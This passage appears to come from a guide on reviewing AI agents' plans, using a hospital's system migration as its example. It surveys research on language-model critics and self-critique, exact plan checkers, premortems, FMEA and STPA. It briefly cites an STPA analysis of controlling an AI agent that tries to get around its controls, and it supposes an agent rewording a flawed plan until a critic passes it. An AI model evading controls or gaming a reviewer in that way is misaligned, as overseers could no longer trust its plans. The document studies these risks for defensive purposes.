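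Qian and colleagues found agents that kept replanning without making progress, misread the simulated result or lost track of the task. In the picture questions, agents often used the video generator to confirm a guess they had already made. If the guess was wrong, a plausible video could make the agent more confident in it. Simulating several rival guesses and comparing them with the evidence might work better, though Qian and colleagues didn't test this.

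Part of the loss may come from the experiment's design. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, as a real one does, so the more an agent simulates, the fewer turns it has left to act. Qian and colleagues also found that agents that simulated more tended to fail more, but this may be because agents simulate more on hard tasks. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a Claude or Gemini model.

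A reviewer can run a small version of these tests before trusting a judge. The hospital could take 20 past changes to its systems, half of which caused trouble, and give the judge an accurate description of each one's effects. If the judge approves many of the bad ones, the hospital should replace it or give it clearer rules before spending money on better predictions.

### Facts that the model cannot know

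Suppose two hospitals have identical licence pages, but one hospital's old booking system also sends letters to family doctors, while nothing else depends on the other's. A world model given only the page and the click has the same input in both cases. If it makes a definite prediction, it must be wrong about one of the hospitals, however much training it has had. At best it can give the probability of losing the letters, which would be 30% if three in ten hospitals send them this way.

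The letters depend on local configuration, meaning the way a particular organisation has set up its software. Other facts belong to the system's hidden state, which affects what will happen but doesn't appear in the model's input. For example:

- whether anyone can still open last month's backup
- whether a program will run at midnight and read the old database
- whether a colleague has the same record open
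- whether the supplier changed the cancellation page last week

The reviewer can add some of these facts to the input. For instance, the inventory of connected systems would let the model link the licence to the letters, if the inventory includes the letters. Somebody has to look at the real system to find the rest.

### Choosing between a prediction and a copy

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher with true screenshots than with predicted descriptions when it was given a tutorial and 50 steps. If a staging copy already exists, a reviewer should therefore run the action there instead of predicting its effects. A copy is most useful when the action is hard to undo, the result depends on local settings, or the plan has many steps, because the copy's software computes each new state, so prediction errors don't build up.

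A world model makes more sense when no copy is possible, or when an agent takes thousands of small actions and nobody could rehearse them all. SeerGuard's action check, for example, took about 1.7 seconds per step. For the hospital's plan, the choice might look like this:

| Action | Where to look first | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Export and import the records | A staging copy with real records | Bookings that patients make during the real import |
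| Switch the website | A staging copy and the web server's log | Printed letters with the old address |
| Text the patients | A trial with a few hundred patients | How the other patients will respond |
| Cancel the licence | A world model, then the contract and the supplier | Anything the supplier doesn't know about the hospital's own systems |
| Delete the old database | A trial restore of the backup | Whether the backup will still open months later |

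For the licence, the prediction is most useful for suggesting questions. If the model predicts that the download button will disappear, the reviewer can ring the supplier and ask. The call takes five minutes, and the answer doesn't depend on the model being right.

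## Using language models to find flaws in a plan

A reviewer can also ask a language model directly what is wrong with a plan. The model can miss a flaw, which may lead to a false approval, or invent one, which may lead to a false rejection.

### Setting up a critic

The agent that wrote the hospital's plan could also criticise it, but if it overlooked the transport service while planning, it may do so again. A different model might catch the omission, although different models can overlook the same things.

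The reviewer can then ask an open question or use a checklist. An open question, such as "What is wrong with this plan?", may turn up a problem nobody expected, or may just produce general advice about protecting patient data. With a checklist, the critic answers the same questions about every step, such as what the step needs and whether an earlier step has provided it. This is more thorough, but only for the questions on the list.

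The critic can judge a plan once, or judge it several times and take the majority verdict. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had a model write plans for stacking blocks, then criticise and revise them. With one critique per plan, the model solved 79.7% of 1,000 problems. With five votes it solved 84.6%, but calls to the model rose from 6,300 to 14,000.

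The critic can give a verdict, comments or both. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) marks plans as pass or fail, grades them between 0 and 1, and classifies their errors into six types. A verdict is easy to act on, but a reviewer can't check it without repeating the review. A comment such as "Step 5 cancels the licence, but the contract requires three months' notice" is easier to check, because the reviewer only has to look at the contract.

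A model's comments may also contradict its verdict. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check correct answers to a puzzle in which four numbers have to make 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some answers just after working out that they were right.

### A critique of one action at a time

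The critic in Bohnet and colleagues' tests looks up each action's preconditions, checks whether they hold, and writes down the resulting state.

Block A is on block B, and blocks B, C and D are on a table. A robot hand has to put B on C and D on B. It can hold one block at a time, and a block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. The hand has four actions:

- Pick up a block from the table, if the block is clear and the hand is empty.
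- Put down the block it is holding on the table.
- Stack the block it is holding on another block, if that block is clear.
- Unstack a block from another block, if the upper block is clear and the hand is empty.

The plan below has six steps and one planted error.

| Step | Do the preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack A from B | Yes: A is on B and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds A. B, C and D are on the table and clear. |
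| 2. Stack A on D | Yes: the hand holds A, and D is clear | A is on D. A, B and C are clear, and the hand is empty. |
| 3. Pick up B | Yes: B is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty | The hand holds B. A is still on D. A and C are clear. |
| 4. Stack B on C | Yes: the hand holds B, and C is clear | B is on C, and A is on D. A and B are clear, and the hand is empty. |
| 5. Pick up D | No: A is on D | The plan fails |
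| 6. Stack D on B | Not reached | |

The check fails at step 5 because of a mistake in step 2. If the hand had put A on the table, D would have been free. Every step looks reasonable on its own, so a critic that doesn't track the state could easily approve this plan.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for a partly wrong reason. In one example from Bohnet and colleagues, the critic correctly rejects a plan for trying to pick up a block that has another on top of it. But it wrongly adds that the lower block isn't on the table, although the plan put it there five steps earlier. A planner acting on this feedback might try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

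### Exact checkers

An ordinary program can make the same check without such slips if someone has written the rules in a formal language. Researchers mostly use PDDL, a successor to STRIPS, and a checker called VAL. As *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains, VAL reports whether the whole plan is valid and identifies the first action whose preconditions fail. In the plan above, that would be step 5.

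For most real plans, nobody has written the rules. A language model can try to write them, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of model-written PDDL had the right meaning, though most had valid syntax. The rules may also be incomplete, and Salas (2026) points out in *Governance Records as Supervision* that a checker establishes correctness only within the rules it has. If the hospital's rules left out the transport service, VAL would accept a plan that strands patients at home.

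### The dispute over self-critique

People often find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, and early work on language models assumed the same was true of the models. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 block-stacking problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, criticised it and tried again until it approved the plan or reached 15 attempts. It solved 40 problems without a critic, 55 with its own critiques, and 88 when VAL, a plan-checking program, replaced it as the critic.

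GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones. The first figure probably overstates how often GPT-4 approves invalid plans. The process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the invalid final plans were ones it had wrongly approved. When Stechly and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on 500 block-stacking plans, it had approved 19% of the invalid ones.

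They also tested it on the number puzzle, on colouring a network so that no two connected points match, and on block stacking with misleading names for the actions. The table gives the share of problems solved and the critic's error rates.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With its own critiques | With an exact checker's critiques | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10% | 21% |
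| Colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 96% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 87% | 19% | 15% |
| Blocks with misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97% |

GPT-4 rejected correct answers as well as approving wrong ones. In the colouring task, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, then kept revising until it ran out of attempts. Its verdicts on that task were 72% accurate, less than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

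Stechly and colleagues credit the exact checker with most of the gains. They repeated the original question up to 25 times, with no critique, and let the checker pick out a correct answer. GPT-4 did better this way than with critiques in every task except ordinary block stacking, the task most like a plan. A precise comment did help there, as GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when the checker also described the first error, compared with 72% when the question was only repeated.

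Jie Huang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about reasoning questions. Bohnet and colleagues report that, in Huang's study, GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored lower on mathematics and common-sense questions after trying to correct their own answers. Those questions didn't come with a list of permitted actions to check the answers against.

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind then reported large gains with no outside checker. Their main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their results on problems with three to five blocks and on those with misleading names include voting.

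| Task | Model alone | With its own critiques | With an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Three to seven blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Blocks with misleading names | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Moving parcels between cities | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Moving parcels, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Finding a way through rooms, harder problems | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

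The low score on the harder parcel problems is mostly due to the planner. Even with an exact checker, the planner solved only 38.8% of them, because it couldn't produce a valid plan for the rest within ten revisions. A critic can only reject plans that don't work, so the planner still has to produce a valid one.

### Why the results differ

The instructions to the critic account for much of the difference. Bohnet and colleagues removed them a piece at a time on problems with three to seven blocks, where the model solved about 56% without a critic:

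| Instructions to the critic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle, the three-part check and an order to verify every action | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% |
| An order to verify every action, without the rules or the three-part check | 64.0% |
| A general request to reason about whether the plan is correct | 57.5% |

A general request was therefore almost useless. The planner's prompt also differed from the one Valmeekam and colleagues had given GPT-4. It contained 16 solved examples instead of one, and it described the puzzles in PDDL instead of English.

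Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with Stechly's critique prompts. Self-critique raised its score from 18.5% to 19.2% in English, and from 39.2% to 65.0% with PDDL and an instruction to reason step by step. The model was the same in both cases, so newer models can't fully explain the gains, but they do matter. Self-critique raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5%, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve at block stacking.

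The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. False approvals were still the most common error in Bohnet and colleagues' tests, and an exact checker did about as well or better on every task in the table. For a reviewer without an exact checker, the useful result is that a critic should work out the state after every step of the plan.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. A more recent paper, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), found no clear benefit from self-critique, but it also used older models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. In one test on 40 solvable problems, a critic that looked only for mechanical errors, such as unknown names, changed the models' success rates by between −5 and +5 percentage points.

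In another test, a critic reviewed each action before the agent took it. An impossible action ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. But with the critic, the agent ran out of turns in 15% of attempts, up from 0.6%, because every rejected proposal used up a turn. The critic could see only the same history as the agent, not the current state. Ten of the problems had no solution, and no model with this critic recognised any of them as unsolvable.

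These tests don't show how well models from 2026 criticise plans. Liu and colleagues tested newer models on a related skill, declining a flawed task, but those agents were doing the tasks themselves. An agent reviewing someone else's plan might do better or worse.

A single training run can also be misleading. Salas trained the model on its own plans, selected either by VAL or by the model itself. After the first run, the model solved 102 of 160 new problems when trained on VAL's selections and 69 when trained on its own. In eight further runs, VAL's selections were clearly better twice and clearly worse once, and the other five runs showed no clear difference.

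### Critics of plans that no program can check

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested critics on 100 action sequences for household tasks such as making a sandwich. The sequences came from people operating a simulated robot, and the researchers marked the unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions by hand. The critics used a short list of common-sense rules and could not see the kitchen.

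| Critic | Share of faults it missed | Share of its reports that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26% | 15% |
| A program with fixed rules | 78% | 29% |

Every fault DeepSeek-R1 reported was real, but it missed almost a third of the actual faults. o4-mini missed fewer but reported some that didn't exist. A reviewer who checks every report by hand would probably prefer o4-mini, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. An agent that changes its plan automatically after each report might do better with DeepSeek-R1.

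The critics often failed to notice when someone picked up an object long before it was needed. They also objected to necessary actions, such as picking up a plate a second time while setting a table. Several rounds of criticism and revision helped. When Gemini 2.5 both criticised and revised, it missed 11% of faults, and only 1% of the faults it reported weren't real. But most of these faults wasted time without harming anyone, so the results don't show whether a critic would notice that a plan endangers a patient.

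Some faults lie in the connections between steps. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that creates a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other. Each step looks fine on its own. The paper's critic is a graph neural network, a model that takes in a diagram of the steps and their links. The researchers trained it on correct plans that they had damaged by swapping tools or removing steps. It scores the whole plan and marks risky steps and links, and a language model may then change up to three of them.

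They compared this with GPT-4o revising its own plans, on 500 requests in each of four collections. On requests for everyday services such as shopping, 72.8% of the original plans matched the reference plan exactly. After GPT-4o's revisions, only 48.2% did, so the revisions must have spoiled at least 24.6% of the plans. With the graph-based critic, 78.8% matched. GPT-4o's revisions also lowered the score in the other three collections.

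These scores don't separate missed faults from invented ones, and a plan that differs from the reference may still work. The graph-based critic also had 3,000 training requests from each collection. The hospital has no comparable training data, but it can still ask a critic which step produces each input that a later step uses.

In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that helped people review code written by ChatGPT. Nat McAleese and colleagues trained it on bugs that people had inserted into code and described. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported more that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The critic could therefore propose faults and a person could reject the false ones, although code is easier to test than most plans.

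At the hospital, the same division of work might go like this. The critic receives the reordered plan, the supplier's contract and the inventory of connected systems. For each step, it has to list the preconditions, quote the document or earlier step that satisfies each one, and describe the state afterwards. It returns three comments:

| Comment | What staff find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contract requires three months' notice, so cancelling in week 20 means paying until week 33 | The clause is in the contract | A real fault, which staff fix by giving notice earlier |
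| The clinic's patients receive a text before their records are in the new system | The import takes place in week 1 and the text goes out in week 2 | An invented fault |
| Nothing shows that staff can open the saved records without the old software | The plan includes a test of the saved copy but names nobody to do it | A gap, which staff fill by naming someone |

The critic doesn't mention patients who will mistake the text message for a scam, because none of its documents do. Staff who receive a list of three problems may think it is complete, so they should make their own list before reading the critic's.

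### How to read a verdict

Suppose 5% of an agent's plans have a serious flaw. The critic catches 80% of the flawed plans and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged plans are flawed, or about 30%. Most flags are false alarms, even though the critic correctly passes 90% of the sound plans, because sound plans outnumber flawed ones 950 to 50. Of the 865 plans that pass, 10 are flawed, or about 1.2%.

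Given the hospital's costs, the reviewer should send back any plan with more than about a 1% chance of a serious flaw. A plan that passes this critic still has a slightly higher chance than that, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a rehearsal on a copy, before approving it.

The same verdict means something different if flaws are rarer or more common:

| Share of plans with a serious flaw | Chance of a flaw if flagged | Chance of a flaw if passed |
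|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |

An agent new to the hospital's systems might belong in the last row. The hospital can estimate the share from its records of earlier plans, if it has any.

A team can estimate the critic's error rates by collecting 20 sound plans, planting one fault in a copy of each, and giving the critic all 40 plans. The estimates will be rough. If the critic finds 16 of the 20 faults, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those an agent makes by itself.

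These figures assume that the critic judges each plan once. If the agent may revise its plan until the critic passes it, a flawed plan gets several chances. Suppose the agent rewords the plan each time without fixing the flaw. If the critic's verdicts are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five versions is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the critic rejected, and whether the agent fixed the faults or only reworded them.

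## Premortems, failure mode analysis and systems-theoretic hazard analysis

The critic overlooked patients who would mistake the hospital's text message for a scam, but a receptionist who answers the phones would probably have thought of them. A reviewer can collect this kind of knowledge in a premortem, a meeting of about an hour in which staff imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which takes longer, a team divides a process into small steps and scores each way a step could fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts ask who or what controls each part of the work and what information that person or system has when acting.

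The agent's step of texting a link to all 400,000 patients can illustrate all three methods. Suppose the hospital has adopted the four-day schedule of 100,000 texts a day.

### Running a premortem

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the meeting as follows:

1. Brief the team on the plan.
2. Announce that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Give everyone a few minutes to write down, alone, every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally keep quiet about.
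4. Have each person read out one reason, starting with the project manager, and keep going round until the list is complete.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The hospital's project manager might tell six colleagues that the text message went out last month and was a disaster. Their notes could include these reasons:

- Patients replied to the text to cancel their appointments, and nobody read the replies (a receptionist).
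- A man saw the message on his partner's phone and found out that she was a patient (a nurse).
- The last batch went out on the Friday before a bank holiday, when the telephone desk was closed until Tuesday (a finance clerk).
- The phone networks took 100,000 identical messages for spam and blocked them (an IT manager).

None of these was among the ten-minute guesses. The reader who made those guesses was working alone and had never opened the hospital's inbox.

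In Klein's own examples, too, the premortem brought out something that one person knew. In a project to give military planners new software, a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting explained in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention. In another organisation, a senior executive pointed out that the team would have too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff. Both are success stories told by the method's inventor, who doesn't describe any session that found nothing or led a team to drop a good plan.

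### What imagining failure changes

Klein based the method on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%. But *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that people gave about 30% more reasons, and that nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good.

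Mitchell and her colleagues also varied whether the event lay in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. Certainty mattered more than timing. People who explained a certain event gave longer explanations with more specific episodes. The person leading a premortem should therefore say that the plan failed. Asking the team to picture next spring and consider what might have gone wrong leaves out the certainty, which seems to be what helps.

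Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Some students did a premortem, while others used methods such as listing pros and cons or only cons. The premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

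Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference to confidence. That is mildly encouraging for a reviewer who works alone, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

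Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and we don't know whether they were, because nobody carried out the flu plan or the security plan. The drop hardly matters for the hospital anyway. With the costs assumed earlier, a reviewer should be about 99% sure that a plan is sound before approving it, so a premortem that lowers the reviewer's confidence from 95% to 80% doesn't change the decision. The reasons for failure that the premortem lists are more useful, because staff can check them and repair the plan.

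An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), described in *The premortem*, provides better evidence on the reasons themselves. They put 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and the others ran a premortem. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the problems that had come up unexpectedly in that project.

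Those 101 people made up only about 17 to 25 teams, and a panel can misjudge which risks are plausible. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the research, also reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests that it did not do better in all of them. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to the hospital's situation, with experienced staff, a technical upgrade and known surprises to look for.

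A premortem can also give people excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. They also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. The participants were working alone on their own goals, so a team reviewing somebody else's plan may behave differently. The project manager can guard against excuses by asking which step of the plan would have to change for each reason on the list, so that "the phone networks let us down" becomes "nobody told the networks in advance".

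There is some evidence that premortems help people carry out a plan. Teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in short field exercises when they had used one. However, *Imagining Threats* discusses experiments by Magne Jørgensen, who found that identifying more risks could make software professionals more optimistic about how much work a project would take and more confident in their estimates. This may be because people feel more in control of risks they have listed. To avoid this, a reviewer could ask one group for the risks and another for the schedule.

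### Scoring failures with FMEA

A premortem depends on what comes to mind in a few minutes. FMEA is more systematic, and engineers have used it since the US military published a procedure in 1949. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up method, which starts with the failure of each component and predicts the effects. A hospital team could apply it to a process as follows:

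1. Divide the process into small steps, such as choosing the patients, looking up their numbers, writing the message and sending it.
2. List the ways each step could fail. These are the failure modes.
3. Write down the effect and likely cause of each one, and any existing check that would catch it.
4. Score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and for detection. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch before it does harm.
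5. Multiply the three scores. The product, called the risk priority number, lies between 1 and 1,000.
6. Start with the highest numbers, change the process, and score it again.

The table shows part of an analysis of the text message, with invented scores.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number now belongs to somebody else | A stranger learns that a person is a patient | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 |
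| Too many patients ring on one day | Urgent callers can't get through | 7 | 7 | 3 | 147 |
| Sending stops halfway | Half the patients hear nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| The link opens a test version of the booking page | Patients make appointments that don't exist | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The product ranks the last failure as less urgent than the third, even though the last involves thousands of imaginary appointments, some for cancer scans, and the third is a delay that staff could fix by sending the remaining messages the next day.

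The scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is not two and a half times as bad as a 4. Suppose that the hospital put real quantities behind the last two rows:

| | Sending stops halfway | Link opens the test version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if it reaches patients | £10,000 | £10,000,000 |
| Chance that it happens | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the check misses it | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
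| Average cost | about £67 | £1,000 |

On these figures, the wrong link causes 15 times as much harm on average, even though the product of its scores is lower. Each extra point on a scale often represents several times as much harm or likelihood. When it does, adding the scores makes more sense than multiplying them. Here the sums are 14 for the wrong link and 12 for the other failure, so the wrong link ranks first. But addition works properly only if a point represents the same multiple on all three scales, and scales are rarely defined precisely enough to tell.

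The car industry has largely stopped using the product. In 2019, its American and German trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces it with action priorities, which a table sets at high, medium or low for each combination of scores. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The first two failures above get a high priority. The other two both get a low one, so the catastrophe now ranks equal to the nuisance instead of below it.

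The wrong link gets a low priority only because of its detection score. A detection score of 5 would make the priority medium, and 7 or more would make it high. A reviewer should therefore ask what the existing check does. Suppose the agent's program opens the link and confirms that a page appears. The test version is also a page, so it would pass this check, and the detection score should perhaps be 9. That raises the product to 180 and the priority to high. A better check is for two members of staff to open the link on their own phones and try to book, which takes about five minutes.

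Teams often disagree about which failures to list as well as how to score them. In 2009, Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber reported on two groups at one London hospital trust that separately analysed how staff used the same two antibiotics. Fewer than one in five of the failures appeared on both lists, and the groups scored and ranked failures differently. Two groups are a tiny sample, but with so little overlap, a single FMEA table will probably leave out many failures that another team would have found. The hospital could have two small groups work separately and then combine their lists, which would probably improve the analysis more than debating whether a severity score should be 7 or 8.

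### Tracing control with STPA

FMEA identifies failures, but harm can also occur when everything works as designed. When the New Zealand hospital's new ordering system stopped accepting recurring scan requests, no component had broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control, with accidents occurring when a person or a program gives a harmful instruction or fails to give a necessary one. Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018).

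The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, one loss would be a patient going without urgent care. One hazard is that urgent callers can't reach the telephone desk.

The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, showing who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The project manager instructs the agent, and the agent instructs the messaging service, which texts patients and sends delivery reports back to the agent. Patients ring the telephone desk, whose receptionists report to a supervisor. The diagram might have seven boxes and fit on one page.

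In the third step, the analysts ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, shown here for the agent's instruction "send the next batch".

| How the instruction can be unsafe | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent never sends the fourth batch, because the first three used up the budget | 100,000 patients don't know about the new page |
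| Somebody gives it when it is harmful | The agent sends a batch while the new page is down | Patients reach an error message and ring instead |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends a batch before staff connect the clinic lists to the new database | Patients arrive at clinics that don't expect them |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps sending after the telephone desk is overloaded | Urgent callers can't get through |

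The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe instruction could come about. These explanations, called causal scenarios, usually involve a controller that misunderstands the situation. In the last row, the agent judges its work by the delivery reports, which show that nearly every message has arrived. The diagram shows no feedback to the agent about the length of the telephone queue. The supervisor assumes that the project manager is watching, and the project manager assumes that the agent will stop if there is trouble. As a result, the agent sends another 100,000 texts on the second morning, even though everybody has done their job.

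The remedy for the gap in the diagram is to have the agent send each batch only after the telephone supervisor confirms that the desk can cope. If the supervisor is off sick, no batch goes out until a named deputy agrees.

STPA only lets analysts examine instructions that are in the diagram, so if they leave out a box, they also miss everything connected to it. It also takes a lot of work. A plan with 25 instructions has 100 cells to fill before analysts start on the causal scenarios, and STPA doesn't score the cells to show which matter most.

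### Comparisons of STPA and FMEA

Most comparisons of STPA with other methods come from people with an interest in STPA. Leveson and her colleagues compared it with the standard aircraft safety assessment, which includes FMEA, using the design of a wheel-braking system. They concluded that STPA found hazards that the standard assessment left out. They know their own method better than anyone, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

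In a controlled experiment in 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis (which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes) to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students derived more safety requirements with STPA, but beginners took longer with it. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also built a software tool for STPA, although their experiment was a fairer test than a comparison by one expert team. They measured the number of requirements, which favours methods that produce long lists.

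Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) carried out an FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system and found results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Members of the team had also worked on the STPA and may have carried ideas from it into the FMEA, which would make the results more alike.

All three comparisons looked at what analysts wrote down. None followed a system in use to find out which predicted hazards led to accidents, so they can't establish which method is more accurate. They also dealt with brakes and train doors, which have known rules of operation, while the hospital's patients are much less predictable.

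### Language models as hazard analysts

Safety researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observes that the leading AI companies publish safety frameworks but describe no structured way of finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published argument that a company could safely use an AI agent even if the agent tried to get around its controls. He derived a list of unsafe control actions and concluded that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends the method as a complement to existing safeguards, or as a check on what they cover. That seems about as much as the evidence supports, because it comes from one analyst's work on a single hypothetical scenario.

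A language model can also carry out the analysis. Much of the work in FMEA and STPA is filling in tables, and a model can draft a hundred cells in about a minute. In 2023, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber had ChatGPT suggest causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, assessed the quality of its answers, and concluded that it might be useful to a human analyst. That year, Yi Qi and colleagues had ChatGPT carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and on a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable to work without human intervention, but thought it might do better than human experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

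Later work gives the language model a larger role. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses a language model to help complete an STPA and keep track of its parts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a self-validating analysis by a language model. Reviewers should treat this self-validation as cautiously as a planner's criticism of its own plans.

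Models can invent things as well as miss them. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by three language models with documents written by experts, first by measuring how similar the texts were and then by checking the best model-written set against the experts' by hand. The models settled requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much. The documents weren't hazard analyses, but unsupported estimates would be a serious fault in an FMEA, where every row contains three estimates. A model asked how often a text will go to the wrong number may answer "4", and a reader couldn't tell that figure from one that a team took from its records.

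Hospital staff could ask the model to cite a record for each score, such as the share of texts that failed in last autumn's flu campaign, and to leave the cell blank if there isn't one. Some omissions are easy to spot in an STPA table because they leave a cell empty. But a model may fill all 100 cells with plausible entries, and staff would then have to separate the real hazards from the padding, which would take five hours at three minutes per cell.

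A model is least suited to replacing the people in a premortem. The method works partly because it makes it safe for junior staff to contradict their boss, and partly because it draws on what those staff have seen. A model can add to the list of reasons the plan might fail, preferably after staff have written their own. Its training data will cover the fact that patients sometimes reply to automated messages, but unless somebody has written it down, the model will have no information that nobody at this hospital reads the replies.

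### What each method adds for the text message

All three methods could identify the overloaded telephone desk, but they prompt different responses. The finance clerk in the premortem remembers the bank holiday. The FMEA team records that too many patients ring and gives the problem a high priority, which might lead to smaller batches. In STPA, the analysts ask why the agent keeps sending, which leads them to give someone the power to stop it.

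Some problems came up in only one of the analyses:

| Method | Problem | Change to the plan | Rough cost for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Nobody reads the patients' replies | A receptionist checks the replies every hour | 6 people for an hour |
| Premortem | A partner reads the message | The text uses a neutral sender name and doesn't mention the hospital | Included above |
| FMEA | The link opens the test version | Two people try to book through it on their own phones | 4 people for half a day |
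| STPA | The agent has no information about the telephone queue | The supervisor approves each batch | 2 people for two days |

Because the case is invented, the table can only illustrate where each method directs attention. Who takes part probably matters as much as which method they use. A good FMEA team might well think of the replies, and a premortem that includes the telephone supervisor might uncover the missing link to the agent.

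The changes can also conflict. A text that doesn't mention the hospital protects a patient from her partner, but it looks even more like a scam, so more people will ring the telephone desk. The reviewer could settle this by letting patients at the first clinic choose how the hospital contacts them, and by announcing the text in advance in letters and on the website.

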